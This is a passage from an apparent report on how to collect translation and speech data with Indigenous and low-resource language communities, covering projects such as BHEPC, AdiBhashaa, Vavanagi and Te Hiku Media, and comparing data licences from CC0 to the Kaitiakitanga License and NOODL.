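Translators also tend to follow the phrasing of the original. Speakers who choose their own words use more natural grammar and local vocabulary, and they talk about topics that government texts don't cover, but someone then has to transcribe and check what they said. *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* (2025) describes how volunteers recorded Puno Quechua, a variety from southern Peru, either by reading sentences aloud or by answering open questions about farming and food. Transcribers kept the hesitations and repetitions in the answers. According to *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (2026), volunteers had validated 30.5 of 34.8 hours of read speech, but only 5.2 of 35.3 hours of spontaneous speech.

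Language archives have the same backlog. Drayton (2025), in *Translating Language Documentation Texts*, cites estimates that transcribing, translating and labelling a recording takes 40 to 150 minutes for every minute of audio. Drayton examined 1,088 recordings in ten collections. Just under half had a translation, and only 28% of the translations named the translator. Researchers had translated 63% of the narratives but only 48% of the conversations, although learners need conversation most. So even where speakers choose what to say, a researcher may decide which recordings are translated for people who don't speak the language.

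Prompts let collectors guide the recordings while leaving speakers some choice over what they say. *VAANI* (2026) describes using pictures to prompt speakers of 105 languages in 165 Indian districts. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which covers a speech recognition project in more than 1,600 languages, reports that a wide choice of prompts let speakers steer the recordings towards topics they cared about.

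*The Thiomi Dataset* (Mutisya, Mugane and colleagues, 2026) combines both methods for ten African languages. Researchers and community coordinators wrote 100,000 English sentences for translation. Separately, speakers made free recordings, which other speakers transcribed. Mutisya and colleagues consider free recording especially valuable for Maasai, Kipsigis and Fulani, whose spelling is less settled. However, their statistics for March 2026 list no recordings in any of the three, so the project had not yet shown that the method works for these languages.

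### AdiBhashaa's division of labour

Two members of the BHEPC team have since described a more careful way of translating set text. Their paper, *AdiBhashaa* (Singh and Kumar, 2025), presents 80,000 Hindi sentences with translations, 20,000 each in Bhili, Mundari, Gondi and Santali. Researchers chose the Hindi sentences from textbooks, government information, political speeches, news, health messages and everyday communication, looking for clear, culturally suitable text that was likely to be useful.

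Experienced teachers and language activists then translated the sentences. Separate validators from the same communities, many of them students or early-career researchers, checked each sentence and its translation for accuracy, natural phrasing and cultural sensitivity. The project settled disagreements in discussion sessions, which also served as training in annotation and linguistic analysis. Separate validation is worth copying because translators easily overlook their own mistakes. But a student may hesitate to correct a respected teacher, so a team should hide the translator's name from the validator.

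AdiBhashaa's translators could change an idiom, example or cultural reference to suit local readers, whereas BHEPC's rules barred additions and deletions. The freer approach should produce better Bhili, but a model may learn wrong translations from sentence pairs whose meanings no longer match. A team can allow adaptation if it labels the adapted sentences and keeps them out of the test set.

Singh and Kumar want speakers to be "co-designers, not merely data annotators". In their account, speakers controlled the wording and the checking, but researchers chose what to translate. "Co-designers" would fit better if teachers could strike out Hindi sentences they thought useless and write replacements. The trained models improved in all four languages, but they still translated out of the tribal languages better than into them. For now, they would help a Hindi-speaking official understand a Santali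 speaker more than they would help the Santali speaker understand the official.

### Vavanagi, a platform run by Hula speakers

Hula has about 10,000 speakers in Papua New Guinea's Central Province. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes a translation platform that began in a WhatsApp group, where members discussing a long-running Bible translation asked whether AI could speed it up. One member with a technical background built the platform with AI coding tools, and its technology has cost less than $20. The Hula group started with the Bible, whereas an outside team would probably have started with health or farming. Of the Indigenous respondents in the survey by Mager and colleagues who objected to any topic, many named religion, so there is good reason to ask each community separately.

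An administrator loads English sentences, and members of the WhatsApp group write Hula translations, adding recordings if they wish. The group's administrators check the translations for clarity, cultural fit and consistency, and return flawed ones with comments. Olewale and colleagues call this review elder-led. Speakers in towns pay into a prize pool that gives village translators 0.10 kina a sentence, which would come to about 1,200 kina for the whole corpus. Because this is a community rewarding its own volunteers, an outside company couldn't cite the rate as a fair wage.

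By early 2026, 77 translators and 4 reviewers had produced 12,124 sentence pairs. The first 2,000 took two weeks and the next 1,500 took three days. Reviewers approved 91% of sentences at the first attempt, which Olewale and colleagues take as a sign that translators and reviewers agree on quality. The rate may also be high because the sentences were short, with a median of eight words, or because the four busy reviewers did not check every one closely. The translations include words borrowed from Tok Pisin, such as *ketolo* for "kettle". Reviewers saw these words as reflecting how people in the village now talk, but an outsider looking for pure Hula might have removed them.

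The corpus contains roughly 100,000 words, compared with about 2.4 million words of Bhili in BHEPC, and the team has not yet trained a translation model on it. Vavanagi is good evidence that a small community can run its own collection, but it's too early to know whether the data will support a useful tool. The platform still requires typed text, which keeps out some of the most fluent elders. The team plans to let them answer by voice while younger speakers transcribe.

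### The Hindi-Gondi project

*Learnings from Technological Interventions in a Low Resource Language* (Mehta, Diddee and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways an earlier Indian project worked with Gondi speakers, and what went wrong. About 2.7 million people in six states speak Gondi, and a 1994 study found seven dialects whose speakers could not understand one another. From 2014, CGNet Swara, a citizen journalism platform, held workshops to compile a thesaurus of words from all six states, including as many as eight for "water". In 2018, more than 80 people turned it into a dictionary of 3,500 words.

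Participants overwhelmingly wanted Gondi to remain one language, and most preferred to standardise on the most widely used forms. The result was a variety "promoted as everyone's language that became nobody's language". A teacher could look up "water" and find a word her pupil had never heard. Mehta and colleagues concluded that a thesaurus might have worked better in schools. Most participants were educated and bilingual, so people who spoke only Gondi had little say in choosing the standard words, though they would have the most trouble with unfamiliar ones.

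Also in 2018, about 20 Gonds translated 230 children's books in ten days. They worked in groups of four or five. People who spoke only Gondi suggested words, bilingual members explained the Hindi, and someone who was used to writing took down the translation. The team later collected translations through a phone app and WhatsApp. Altogether, it gathered more than 60,000 translations but could use only 26,240.

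Three Gondi speakers scored samples from each source out of 100. The books averaged 65, the app 59 and WhatsApp 37. The samples were small and children's stories may be easier to translate, but the books may also have scored higher because group members argued over words before writing anything down. When the team paid by the sentence on WhatsApp, some people rushed. Careful translators, who might spend ten minutes on a sentence and ask neighbours for a word, saw others earn more for worse work and withdrew. The team discarded nearly 12,000 sentences, went back to volunteers and now recommends fixed salaries.

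The translations came from at least three dialects, and the team had no process for checking which one each sentence used. The model trained on these translations did not work properly for any of the dialects.

### Settling dialect and spelling

A team can avoid that outcome by recording each speaker's home district and their own name for their variety. Developers can then train on one variety or several, and tell users which they used. BHEPC's restriction to the Jhabua region helps here.

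Spelling is harder to settle. Variant spellings leave a model fewer examples of each form in an already small dataset, and learners usually want consistency. But Liu, Richardson and colleagues (2022), in *Not always about you*, point out that standardisation often conflicts with the aims of communities reviving a language, which see variation as part of its health. Hutchinson and colleagues regard spelling differences as a community's prerogative, and give the example of an Aboriginal people in Western Australia who spell their own name Nyungar, Noongar or Nyoongar according to preference.

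Standardising may not remove the variation. The BHEPC team merged many variant forms, but the Bhili test sentences in its paper still use both *se* and *chhe* for "is". *Chhe* is also the Gujarati form, and both may be normal in a district close to Gujarat.

The best solution is to store what the speaker wrote in one field and a standardised version in another, along with the rules for converting one to the other. Developers get consistent text, and speakers can change the rules later without losing the original. The team should also explain what its spelling leaves out. Mutisya and colleagues omitted tone marks when writing Kikuyu, Luo, Kipsigis and Maasai, and expect this to limit the accuracy of speech recognition.

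### Why two translators may disagree

Projects often measure quality by how far two people agree when they rate translations. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each accept half of 100 translations and reach the same verdict on 80. They would agree on about 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

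Singh and colleagues report agreement of 0.59 for BHEPC's Hindi-to-Bhili translations but don't name the statistic. The figure comes from an exercise in which two translators marked errors in each other's versions of the same 250 sentences and graded their severity. If the 0.59 measures agreement between those two sets of ratings, the translators were judging different texts, so their ratings should differ wherever one version was better.

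Two people rating the same Bhili sentence can also disagree for good reasons. One may mark a Gujarati-looking word as an error while the other uses it at home, or one may want a more formal phrase. In Gondi, two translators could choose different words for "water" and both be right. Other disagreements come from mistakes, such as a missing phrase, and the single figure of 0.59 can't show how many of the disagreements were of this kind.

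The figure isn't low for this method. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) reports kappas of 0.26 to 0.54 for the same kind of error marking in language pairs such as Chinese–English and English–Russian, where spelling is standardised. Agreement also depends on who the raters are. In *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026), a study of a language of north-east India, two trained evaluators rated 50 translations with a kappa of 0.67, but agreement between the linguistic expert and an untrained native speaker was only 0.13. The study attributes this to different readings of the rating scale. That is plausible, but the speaker may also have noticed things that mattered less to specialists. A team that drops such a rater to improve its agreement score may lose the only ordinary user among its raters.

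High agreement can also be misleading. Reviewers in the Thiomi project agreed with a kappa above 0.82 in every language, but experts who checked a sample of the approved sentences passed only 75% of the Kamba ones. If the sample was typical, about 20,000 of the Kamba sentences that no expert saw would also fail. Either the reviewers were too lenient, or the experts wanted a form of Kamba that most people don't write.

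A team should therefore review a sample of disagreements together with speakers and sort them into mistakes and differences of dialect, spelling or taste. It can correct the mistakes and keep both versions in the other cases. Vavanagi's translators asked for a way to enter several Hula versions of one English sentence. Automatic scores are a poor substitute for this work. When Singh and colleagues tested translation from Hindi into Bhili, the better of their automatic scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings.

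### Correcting machine drafts

Speakers corrected machine drafts for part of BHEPC, and AdiBhashaa plans to do the same in its next phase. Drafts save typing and can remind a translator of a word. In a trial with 150 sentences, Mehta and colleagues showed Gondi translators a few suggested words for each sentence, and the translators used about two-thirds of them (3.66 of 5.56 on average). They often preferred typing a suggested word to clicking on it, because clicking interrupted their flow.

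A complete draft influences a speaker more than a list of words does, because it sets the vocabulary and word order before the speaker has thought about the sentence. The output of BHEPC's best model sometimes included invented content and omitted details. Omissions are especially easy to miss because the rest of the sentence may still read well. If the team trains the next model on the corrected drafts, any Hindi phrasing that reviewers leave in can become more common.

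Singh and Kumar argue that letting reviewers accept, correct or reject drafts "keeps meaningful decision-making power" with the communities. Reviewers do make the final decision on each sentence. But researchers choose the text and a model drafts the translation, so speakers have less influence than if they wrote the translation themselves.

Singh and colleagues report that machine drafts substantially reduced human effort, but they publish no timings or quality comparison. A team could test this cheaply by giving translators 200 sentences, half with drafts and half without, and asking other speakers to compare the translations without knowing which began as drafts. Translators should be free to delete a draft and start again for the same hourly pay. They should never work from drafts when translating test sentences, because a benchmark built from one model's output will be biased towards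 that model.

### Removing sacred, private and seasonal material

The BHEPC team screened its text for personal information, hate speech and duplicates. This screening was suitable for news and textbooks, but the folklore and songs the team is now adding need a different check, because software can't detect that only certain families may sing a particular song.

The order of the checks matters. In the Thiomi project, three people listen to every recording to judge its quality. If a speaker has mentioned a family quarrel, all three will hear about it before anyone decides whether to cut it. The speaker should therefore listen first and mark anything to remove. Then someone entitled to hear knowledge that belongs to a clan or family should check for it before the recording goes to the ordinary reviewers. Liu and colleagues likewise advise editing recordings before release when elders ask for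 gossip or culturally sensitive material to be removed.

Some peoples tell certain stories only in winter. An archive can close a file for the rest of the year, but a model trained on the story could reproduce parts of it in any season. Such stories should stay out of the training data unless their keepers decide otherwise. The team's log should record each removal without describing the removed material.

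### Who holds the decisions

Olewale and colleagues propose a scale for comparing projects by who starts them, designs them, runs them and governs the data:

1. Outsiders consult the community but do the daily work.
2. Community members contribute data or feedback to a project that outsiders plan and control.
3. Community members run the daily work on a design from outside.
4. Outsiders start the project, but the community substantially reshapes its goals and methods.
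5. The community starts, runs and governs the project.

"Community-engaged" corresponds to level 2. The table compares who made the main decisions in three of the projects, according to their published accounts.

| Decision | BHEPC | AdiBhashaa | Vavanagi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the project | Ministry and researchers | Researchers | Hula speakers |
| Choosing the source text | Researchers | Researchers | Hula administrator |
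| Wording the translations | Speakers, some from machine drafts | Speakers | Speakers |
| Settling the spelling | Researchers, using speakers' lexicon | Not described | Hula translators and reviewers |
| Controlling the data | Researchers | "Co-governed", without details | Hula community |

This evidence supports calling BHEPC and AdiBhashaa "community-engaged", but "community-led" would overstate how much speakers decided. Vavanagi's level 5 is a self-rating, but the account of how the project began and who runs it supports that rating. Even there, one administrator and four reviewers hold most of the power, and other Hula speakers might want a say in who fills those posts.

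A project can be good even at a low level. Liu and colleagues describe one that would probably rate as level 1. It concerns Cayuga, an Indigenous North American language with about 50 elderly first-language speakers. Two linguists asked community members whether software that splits words into meaningful parts would help them teach. Teachers already found colour-coding these parts useful, and the community agreed that the software would help. One linguist then split about 50 words a week, starting with words from a published grammar, and the other trained models on them. When the paper was written, they had covered 262 words and planned to report back to the community once the models were more accurate. The community decided whether the tool was worth making, and the work took up little of the elders' time.

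That time is very scarce in some communities. Karuk, in northern California, has about 25 speakers, including five Master Speakers, fluent members who teach apprentices. One speaker wanted all the others to meet at least once a month and help one another find words. Another described sitting alone and thinking about the friends he used to talk with. Liu and colleagues conclude that work with elders has to allow for grief, which is hard to reconcile with a weekly quota of recordings. They also surveyed 23 language teachers from four communities. Most thought speech recognition could be useful, but about one in six did not, and one respondent said it took money away from speech communities.

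For *It's how you do things that matters*, Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson (2024) interviewed 17 people working on language technology with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities in Australia. All of them said that a project must start from a community need and that researchers should make the mutual benefits clear at the outset. Many warned against arriving with a solution, and suggested showing people existing tools and letting them experiment. Cooper and colleagues also recommend working through representative bodies and agreeing early on how to share decisions and ownership. Most of the interviewees were non-Indigenous and none came from a Torres Strait Islander community, so the study is better evidence of what practitioners have learned than of what communities want.

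Vavanagi began with a need that Hula speakers had identified. A team that already has funding for a translation corpus can't start that way, but before choosing source text it can show people a rough translation tool and ask what they would use it for. If they say songs for children or letters to the bank, the team should collect sentences of that kind first.

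## Choosing who may use the data

Once speakers have removed what should stay within the community, someone has to decide who may use the rest. The team can allow only uses consistent with its promises to speakers, so if a speaker refused commercial use, a later licence cannot permit it. Within those limits, the team can publish the corpus on a public website, keep it in a closed archive or choose something in between.

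A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, so only someone with the right to refuse that permission can grant it. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) lists copyright, data protection law, contracts, confidentiality and technical locks among the sources of that right. A team that translated someone else's sentences also needs to check that the owner of the source text allows the planned release.

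### Options from open to closed

| Option | Who may use the data | Who decides | Cost of running it | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public domain (CC0) or attribution licence (CC BY) | Anyone, for any purpose | The rights holder, once | Almost nothing after release | Nobody on paper, but few people have the computing power to benefit |
| Non-commercial licence (CC BY-NC) | Anyone not aiming at commercial gain | Users judge their own case, or ask the holder | Low, mainly answering questions | Companies, including speakers' own |
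| Academic access on request | Researchers the holder approves | Usually the research team | Staff time for each request | Companies, and speakers without a university post |
| Gated download | Anyone who accepts the terms, or whom the holder approves | The holder | Low if automatic, higher with review | People who refuse the terms or fail the review |
| Community licence | Depends on the user's purpose, location or values | The community or a body acting for it | Negotiation, and upkeep of the terms | Users who can't pay or whose purpose the community rejects |
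| Graded archive access | Differs from file to file | Depositor, archive or community | Cataloguing and requests, for decades | Often anyone who can't reach the depositor |
| Model or service without the data | Nobody outside, though others may use the tool | Whoever runs the service | High, for servers, engineers and updates | Researchers who want to inspect the data or build on them |

CC0 and CC BY are standard legal texts from Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation. With CC0, the holder gives up all the rights it legally can. CC BY lets anyone use the data if they credit the source. The holder can add a share-alike condition (CC BY-SA), which requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to release it on the same terms. The holder can't take back any of these permissions but can open a restricted corpus later, so a team should begin with the tighter option if speakers are undecided.

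CC BY-NC adds a ban on commercial use, but the holder can still approve specific commercial uses separately. On Tupu.nz, a website of New Zealand's Ministry of Māori Development (Te Puni Kōkiri), the *Copyright* page names the ministry as the body to ask. A language dataset needs an equally clear contact so that companies willing to pay know whom to negotiate with.

Gated download requires users to fill in a form before they can get the files. Tarkowski (2026) describes in *NOODL* how data holders can use Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, to register access requests and monitor use without fully closing a dataset. If approval is automatic, anyone who accepts the terms gets access, so the holder has a list of users but turns almost nobody away. Human review lets the holder refuse applicants, but someone has to read every application.

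Language archives usually set access file by file. The Archive of the Indigenous Languages of Latin America (AILLA), at the University of Texas, has long used four grades: open to users who log in, protected by a password, closed until a set date, and available only with permission from the depositor or another named person. The Endangered Languages Archive (ELAR) in Berlin and PARADISEC, an Australian archive for the Pacific and nearby regions, also let depositors open some files and restrict others. Grading suits a mixed collection because the archive can release a word list while a wedding song is still in dispute. But the depositor is often a visiting linguist, who may retire or die without naming a successor. These grades also predate the current demand for training data. They control only who can open a file, so the archive needs a separate condition on whether that person may train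 a model with it.

New Zealand's national audiovisual archive, Ngā Taonga, has tried to correct the bias towards depositors. Under a framework it announced in 2020 through the news site Scoop, the *kaitiaki*, or traditional guardians, of Māori recordings are "on an equal footing with depositors and copyright holders". A guardian may be a person, a family, a tribe or a legal body such as a trust board, and must show a connection by descent or a calling that creates a duty to protect the material. The archive is only the material's steward. An archive holding old Bhili tapes could give guardians the same standing even if a linguist's heirs own the copyright.

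The last option is for the community to keep the data and offer only a tool built from them. People can then transcribe or translate without receiving the recordings. This protects the data better than a licence that users could ignore, but the community has to pay for servers and engineers for as long as the tool runs. Developers could also collect the tool's output and use it to train a competing tool. Te Hiku Media, the best-known organisation using this approach, forbids this in its terms.

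### Te Hiku Media and its Māori recordings

Te Hiku Media is a tribal radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand. According to its own history, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, it has supported the use of Māori and other Indigenous languages for more than 30 years. Its broadcasts contained plenty of spoken Māori, but speech recognition also needs matching text, so in 2018 Te Hiku ran a competition in which groups of speakers read set phrases aloud for prizes. In ten days, about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours.

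Te Hiku trained its own models because large technology companies "didn't (yet) care", as Mahelona put it in a talk for the organisation, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022). By then it had Māori speech recognition, synthetic speech, a system that corrected learners' pronunciation as they read, and $15 million in funding. Mahelona also advised other communities to use open software but keep their data off "free" platforms such as YouTube and Facebook. Te Hiku benefits from other people's open code while restricting its own recordings. Code that a company chose to publish is rather different from the voices of 2,500 people who were helping their language, though a critic could still call this one-sided.

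Te Hiku turned down companies' offers to buy those recordings, as Azin and colleagues report. A sale would have brought in money once, and the buyer could then have sold Māori speech products in competition with Te Hiku's own. The refusal did not keep the language out of commercial models, since OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, covered Māori using audio gathered from the internet. But Te Hiku kept a large, clean set of recordings with matching text, and the power to decide what people built from it.

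It exercises that power through Kaitiakitanga licences (*kaitiakitanga* means roughly "guardianship"). Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers its online language service, which other developers can use in their software. Applicants may have access if their intentions fit Māori *tikanga* (customs and protocols) and values. According to the licence, public tools are important, but most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from them. "By simply opening access," it says, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally".

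Kukutai (2024), writing in *Science*, lists the uses that the service's licence forbids, including surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building Māori corpora and anything inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty. Users must also sign a legally binding agreement. Without the ban on building corpora, a developer could send thousands of hours of Māori radio through the service, collect the transcripts and train a competing model without seeing Te Hiku's recordings. The licence for Kaituhi, another of Te Hiku Media's tools, has a similar ban that also covers training language models.

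The licences differ on who is the guardian of users' data. An organisation that sends recordings through the Papa Reo service remains their guardian and decides whether Te Hiku Media may use them to improve the service. With Rongo, the pronunciation app, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of whatever learners share. This division is sensible because a tribal archive can manage its own recordings, while a single learner probably can't. But learners need to understand the arrangement before they start recording.

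A test based on *tikanga* lets Te Hiku refuse a harmful use that lawyers didn't foresee. It also makes decisions hard to predict, especially for overseas developers who don't know Māori custom. Te Hiku could help by publishing short accounts of requests it has accepted and refused. Its authority is also open to question, because it doesn't represent all the tribes that speak Māori. The ban on using the service to build a corpus applies to Māori companies elsewhere in the country as well as to foreign ones, unless Te Hiku makes an exception.

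Te Hiku Media calls its Kaitiakitanga License "a living license" and expects to keep changing it, so anyone who wants to use its tools should ask for the current terms. In October 2023, Te Hiku explained in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* that its small team can't answer every request and gives priority to Indigenous communities and those committed to supporting them. In 2026 Azin and colleagues still presented the licence as a working example of community control.

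Other Māori organisations are now building the storage that such control depends on. Mathieson (2026) reports in *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* that Te Kāhui Raraunga, the operational arm of a group of tribal leaders, plans a network independent of government where Māori organisations can keep their data. Few communities have anything comparable. A Bhili association would need engineers and a steady income, as well as a licence, to copy Te Hiku.

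### Licences that charge by location

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) is for communities that want to share their data widely but expect something back from richer users. Okorie and Omino, legal scholars in South Africa and Kenya, developed it in 2024 with other researchers. The single licence sets different terms for users in developing countries and users elsewhere. Both groups must credit the source and share any adapted version on the same terms. Users outside developing countries must also provide a benefit before they use the data. The dataset's provider decides whether that benefit is money, computing power, training or an equal part in the work.

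*The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a summary by CIPIT, the Kenyan law centre that helped develop the licence, sets out the other main terms. Permission ends automatically if a user breaks the conditions, but the user can restore it by correcting the breach within 30 days. If a country stops being classed as developing, its users have five years to adjust. Anyone who sends the data to a richer country has to verify where the recipient is. That condition appears to rule out putting a copy on an ordinary public website, which people in any country can open.

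The NOODL licence was first used for a speech dataset in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers. Tarkowski reports that people who helped create the dataset took part in workshops to design the rules for sharing it, and that they chose NOODL. In April 2026 it was still the only dataset under the licence. The table applies the published descriptions of the licence to some possible users of the Dholuo data.

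| User | What the licence appears to require | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher living in Kenya | Credit, and the same licence for adapted data | Can't freely pass the data to colleagues in Europe |
| Kenyan company selling a Dholuo app at home | Disputed | May be unable to charge the people it serves |
| Dholuo speaker living in London | Unclear | Comes from Africa but lives outside it |
| Chinese company | Same terms as the Kenyan researcher | Pays nothing, however large it is |
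| American company | The agreed benefit, before any use | Has to negotiate if the provider has named no benefit |

Sources close to the licence disagree with Tarkowski about the Kenyan company. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may sell products only outside those countries and "cannot sell products or outputs from the datasets to the members of their community", and CIPIT gives the same rule. Tarkowski reads the legal text as containing no general restriction on commercial use. The rule would stop a local firm from overcharging the people who supplied the recordings, but also a small firm from charging them a fair price to keep an app running. Until the drafters clear this up, a company should get written permission from the dataset's provider.

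The London speaker's position also depends on the wording. Okorie and Omino refer to users "in or from" Africa and developing nations, while CIPIT's summary defines a recipient as a citizen and resident of a developing country. Members of a language community who have emigrated often want to use its recordings, so a licence should explicitly exempt them.

NOODL's benefit requirement doesn't apply to China because the licence relies on the World Bank's list of high-income countries. Some people consulted on the draft preferred to separate Africa from everywhere else, as the South African laboratory Lelapa AI did in its Esethu licence. According to Lelapa AI's *A Global First*, foreign companies pay to use the data, and the money funds the collection of more. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes the licence's first test, a speech dataset in isiXhosa, a South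 African language. It calls the dataset "open-source", although the usual definition doesn't allow different terms for different groups of users.

Neither boundary would work well for Bhili. Under NOODL, a software company in Bengaluru would get a Bhili corpus for free, while a small university in Greece would have to pay. Under Esethu's division, Bhili speakers would count as foreigners. Both licences address inequality between countries, but what matters most to a tribal community in India is inequality between its members and their own country's institutions. A Bhili licence could instead let speakers and non-profit schools use the data for free, and charge any company above a certain revenue, wherever it is based.

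Joshi and colleagues released the ELR-1000 recipes under the Karya Public License, an Indian example. Users have to check its terms to learn whether a company may train a product on the recipes and whether it would owe the contributors anything for doing so, because the word "public" doesn't make either clear. The coordinators should have explained these terms to the women before recording began.

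More communities may soon write their own terms. In September 2026 UNESCO, Microsoft and GovLab, a research centre, held a meeting in New York on data commons, in which communities set the conditions for access to their linguistic and cultural data. An accompanying programme will train five or six Indigenous-led initiatives. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) points out that none of this is binding and that Microsoft, one of the hosts, is a technology company with an interest in the terms.

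### Traditional Knowledge labels

Sometimes a community has no legal right to license its own material. A linguist who recorded songs in 1965 may have left the copyright to a university, and many older recordings are already in the public domain. Local Contexts, an organisation founded by the scholars Jane Anderson and Kim Christen, created Traditional Knowledge (TK) Labels for such cases. A community chooses a label, adapts the wording and has the archive display it with the recording. Communities can use labels to give the correct attribution, to say that people should hear the material only in a certain season or that it is for women only, or to object to commercial use.

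Only communities may issue the labels. A museum or research team that has not yet found the right people can instead display a notice acknowledging that Indigenous people have an interest in the material. Brown and colleagues see labels and notices as a way to make a community's authority visible to later researchers in a dataset's metadata.

Unlike a licence, a label neither grants nor withholds legal permission. Suppose a team releases songs under CC BY and the singers' village adds a non-commercial label. A company could sell a product made from the songs against the village's wishes and still comply with the licence, provided it gives credit. The village could complain publicly, and a reputable company might well withdraw the product, but the label alone gives the village no legal claim. A team that controls the copyright should therefore make the licence match the label. It should also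 put the label in each file's record, because developers who combine many datasets may never open the page where the archive displays it.

### What "academic and non-commercial" permits

Singh and colleagues offer the Bhili corpus, BHEPC, for "academic and non-commercial purposes". The phrase can mean that a use must be both academic and non-commercial, or that either is enough. A schoolteacher who makes a free reading app isn't selling anything or doing research, so whether she may use the corpus depends on how the team reads "and".

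Creative Commons defines non-commercial use as "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". This definition depends on the purpose of the use, so a charity's use can count as commercial, just as a company's can. The word "primarily" is very open to interpretation. Okorie and Omino report that the ambiguity has left users uncertain and may have cost data creators income.

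A university laboratory might use a company's money to train a Bhili speech recogniser. This is ordinary research if the laboratory publishes the model and the company receives no more than anyone else. But if the contract gives the company the model a year early, the laboratory is developing the company's product, even if a professor signs the paper. An application form should therefore require applicants to state who is paying and what the sponsor will receive.

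A non-commercial licence excludes a Bhili speaker who starts a business selling a dictionary app for ₹20 a month, even if she never makes a profit, because she intends to be paid. The same licence lets a wealthy foreign university use the sentences for free. Few communities would want this, so the licence could let speaker-owned businesses use the data for free, or the holder could offer them a separate agreement.

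Government apps are a somewhat easier case. A free translation app for clinics is not meant to make money, though a licence limited to academic use would still exclude it. The ministry will probably hire a contractor to build it, and the contractor may want to reuse the model for paying clients. In BHEPC's case, the Ministry of Tribal Affairs may already have its own rights under the funding agreement, in which case the published terms would not limit it. A clear licence would permit free public services and require contractors to delete their copies when the work ends.

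A non-commercial condition is hardest to apply when researchers train a model for a paper and a company later sells it. The training was non-commercial, and the company sells the model without the sentences used to train it. Whether the condition still applies depends on whether the law treats a model as a copy or adaptation of its training data, which courts in most countries have not settled. Some licences make the question irrelevant by placing no restrictions on the results people obtain from the data, as the permissive version of the Linux Foundation's *Community Data License Agreement* does. Creative Commons licences don't govern uses that copyright exceptions already allow, so where the law lets anyone train a model without permission, a non-commercial condition may not even cover the training.

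A signed access agreement can state that a non-commercial condition applies to any model trained on the data. It can also prohibit selling such a model without a new agreement and specify who would negotiate one. The access agreement binds only those who sign it, which is a reason to combine the non-commercial condition with gated access instead of posting the files openly.

### The argument over open release

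Supporters of open release argue first that it lets other people find errors in a dataset and test whether a model is as good as its developers claim. With BHEPC, outsiders could check how many of the translators' disagreements were mistakes and how many were differences of dialect. These checks don't require open access, since a data holder can let reviewers in under conditions, as the FAIR principles allow. But someone outside the research team should decide on requests from people who doubt its results.

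They also argue that developers will leave a language out of widely used models if they can't easily obtain its data. Over a billion people now use AI, and a Bhili speaker whose phone supports only Hindi will use Hindi. Developers of free models often avoid datasets with unusual conditions, because checking each licence takes a lawyer's time. Communities can reply that a company that wants their language can come and negotiate. Companies did make offers for Māori, but they may not for a language as small as Hula, because it would bring a large company few customers. If nobody wants to buy the data, restricting it gives the community no bargaining power, and the data will probably go unused.

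Speakers may get poor answers in their own language even if they supply the data. Singh and Kumar's models, for example, translated out of four tribal languages better than into them. A community could negotiate to make access conditional on a minimum translation quality in both directions.

Another argument for open access is that it helps recordings survive. Files that hundreds of people have copied will outlast the closure of an institute or the loss of a password, while a recording that only one retired linguist can release may become inaccessible even though an archive still has it. This is a real danger for languages with a handful of speakers. But preserving a file doesn't require letting everyone use it. The team can place closed copies in two archives and give another to the community. It can also name a successor for each person who controls access and set a date when the restriction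 ends unless someone renews it.

Okorie and Omino illustrate the case for restriction with an invented story about four African researchers who build a dataset in 20 languages. Their funder releases it under CC0, and a global company turns it into a translation tool that local schools can't afford. The story draws on Okorie and Omino's conversations with people in the field, but it can't show how often this happens. Companies also give away many translation tools, which would weaken the complaint about price.

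Tarkowski makes a related argument that doesn't depend on high prices. A company with its own computing power can combine an open dataset with others and release a product before local developers have raised any money. Even if the product is free, it may leave no market for theirs. This version seems more convincing, though the Mozilla Foundation, which commissioned Tarkowski's report, has a stake in the debate because it also supported NOODL's development. The harm is also easier to accept if there would otherwise be no tool.

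Some people consider losing control of their data a harm in itself. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports on a workshop by the technologist Amber Craig, who compares the export of Māori data with the surveying and taking of Māori land. Craig warns that companies will make money from the data and "sell it back to our own people". An open licence with generous funding wouldn't meet this objection, because the community would still have no power to refuse. It also wouldn't protect sacred or private material, for which the case for restriction is strongest and doesn't depend on whether anyone profits.

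Restrictions can exclude the users a community would most like to help, as Okorie and Omino partly concede. If a public download carries a non-commercial notice, a careful local start-up will stay away, while the files are copied by less scrupulous developers whom the data holder may be unable to trace. Gated access reduces this problem because dishonest developers at least have to apply, but somebody has to pay to run it.

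### Projects that chose openness

Many projects have decided that openness is worth the risk. Volunteers recorded Puno Quechua through Common Voice, a Mozilla project that dedicates its recordings to the public domain under CC0. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, released its translation, sentiment and named-entity datasets under CC BY, and its MakerereNLP project's datasets under the share-alike version. The *Proceedings of Resources for African Indigenous Languages (RAIL) 2026 @ LREC 2026* (2026) describe a grammatically labelled corpus of Ògè, a Nigerian language, that its creators will release through a South African public repository.

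In some of these examples, researchers rather than the community chose openness, and funders often make that choice for researchers. According to Tarkowski, organisations that fund African datasets typically require CC0. When Okorie asked workshop participants to choose a licence for an imagined dataset, many turned out to be using open licences without fully understanding them. A volunteer who clicks "agree" on a website may understand them even less. Funders could let each project choose its licence and ask only that it publish its reasons.

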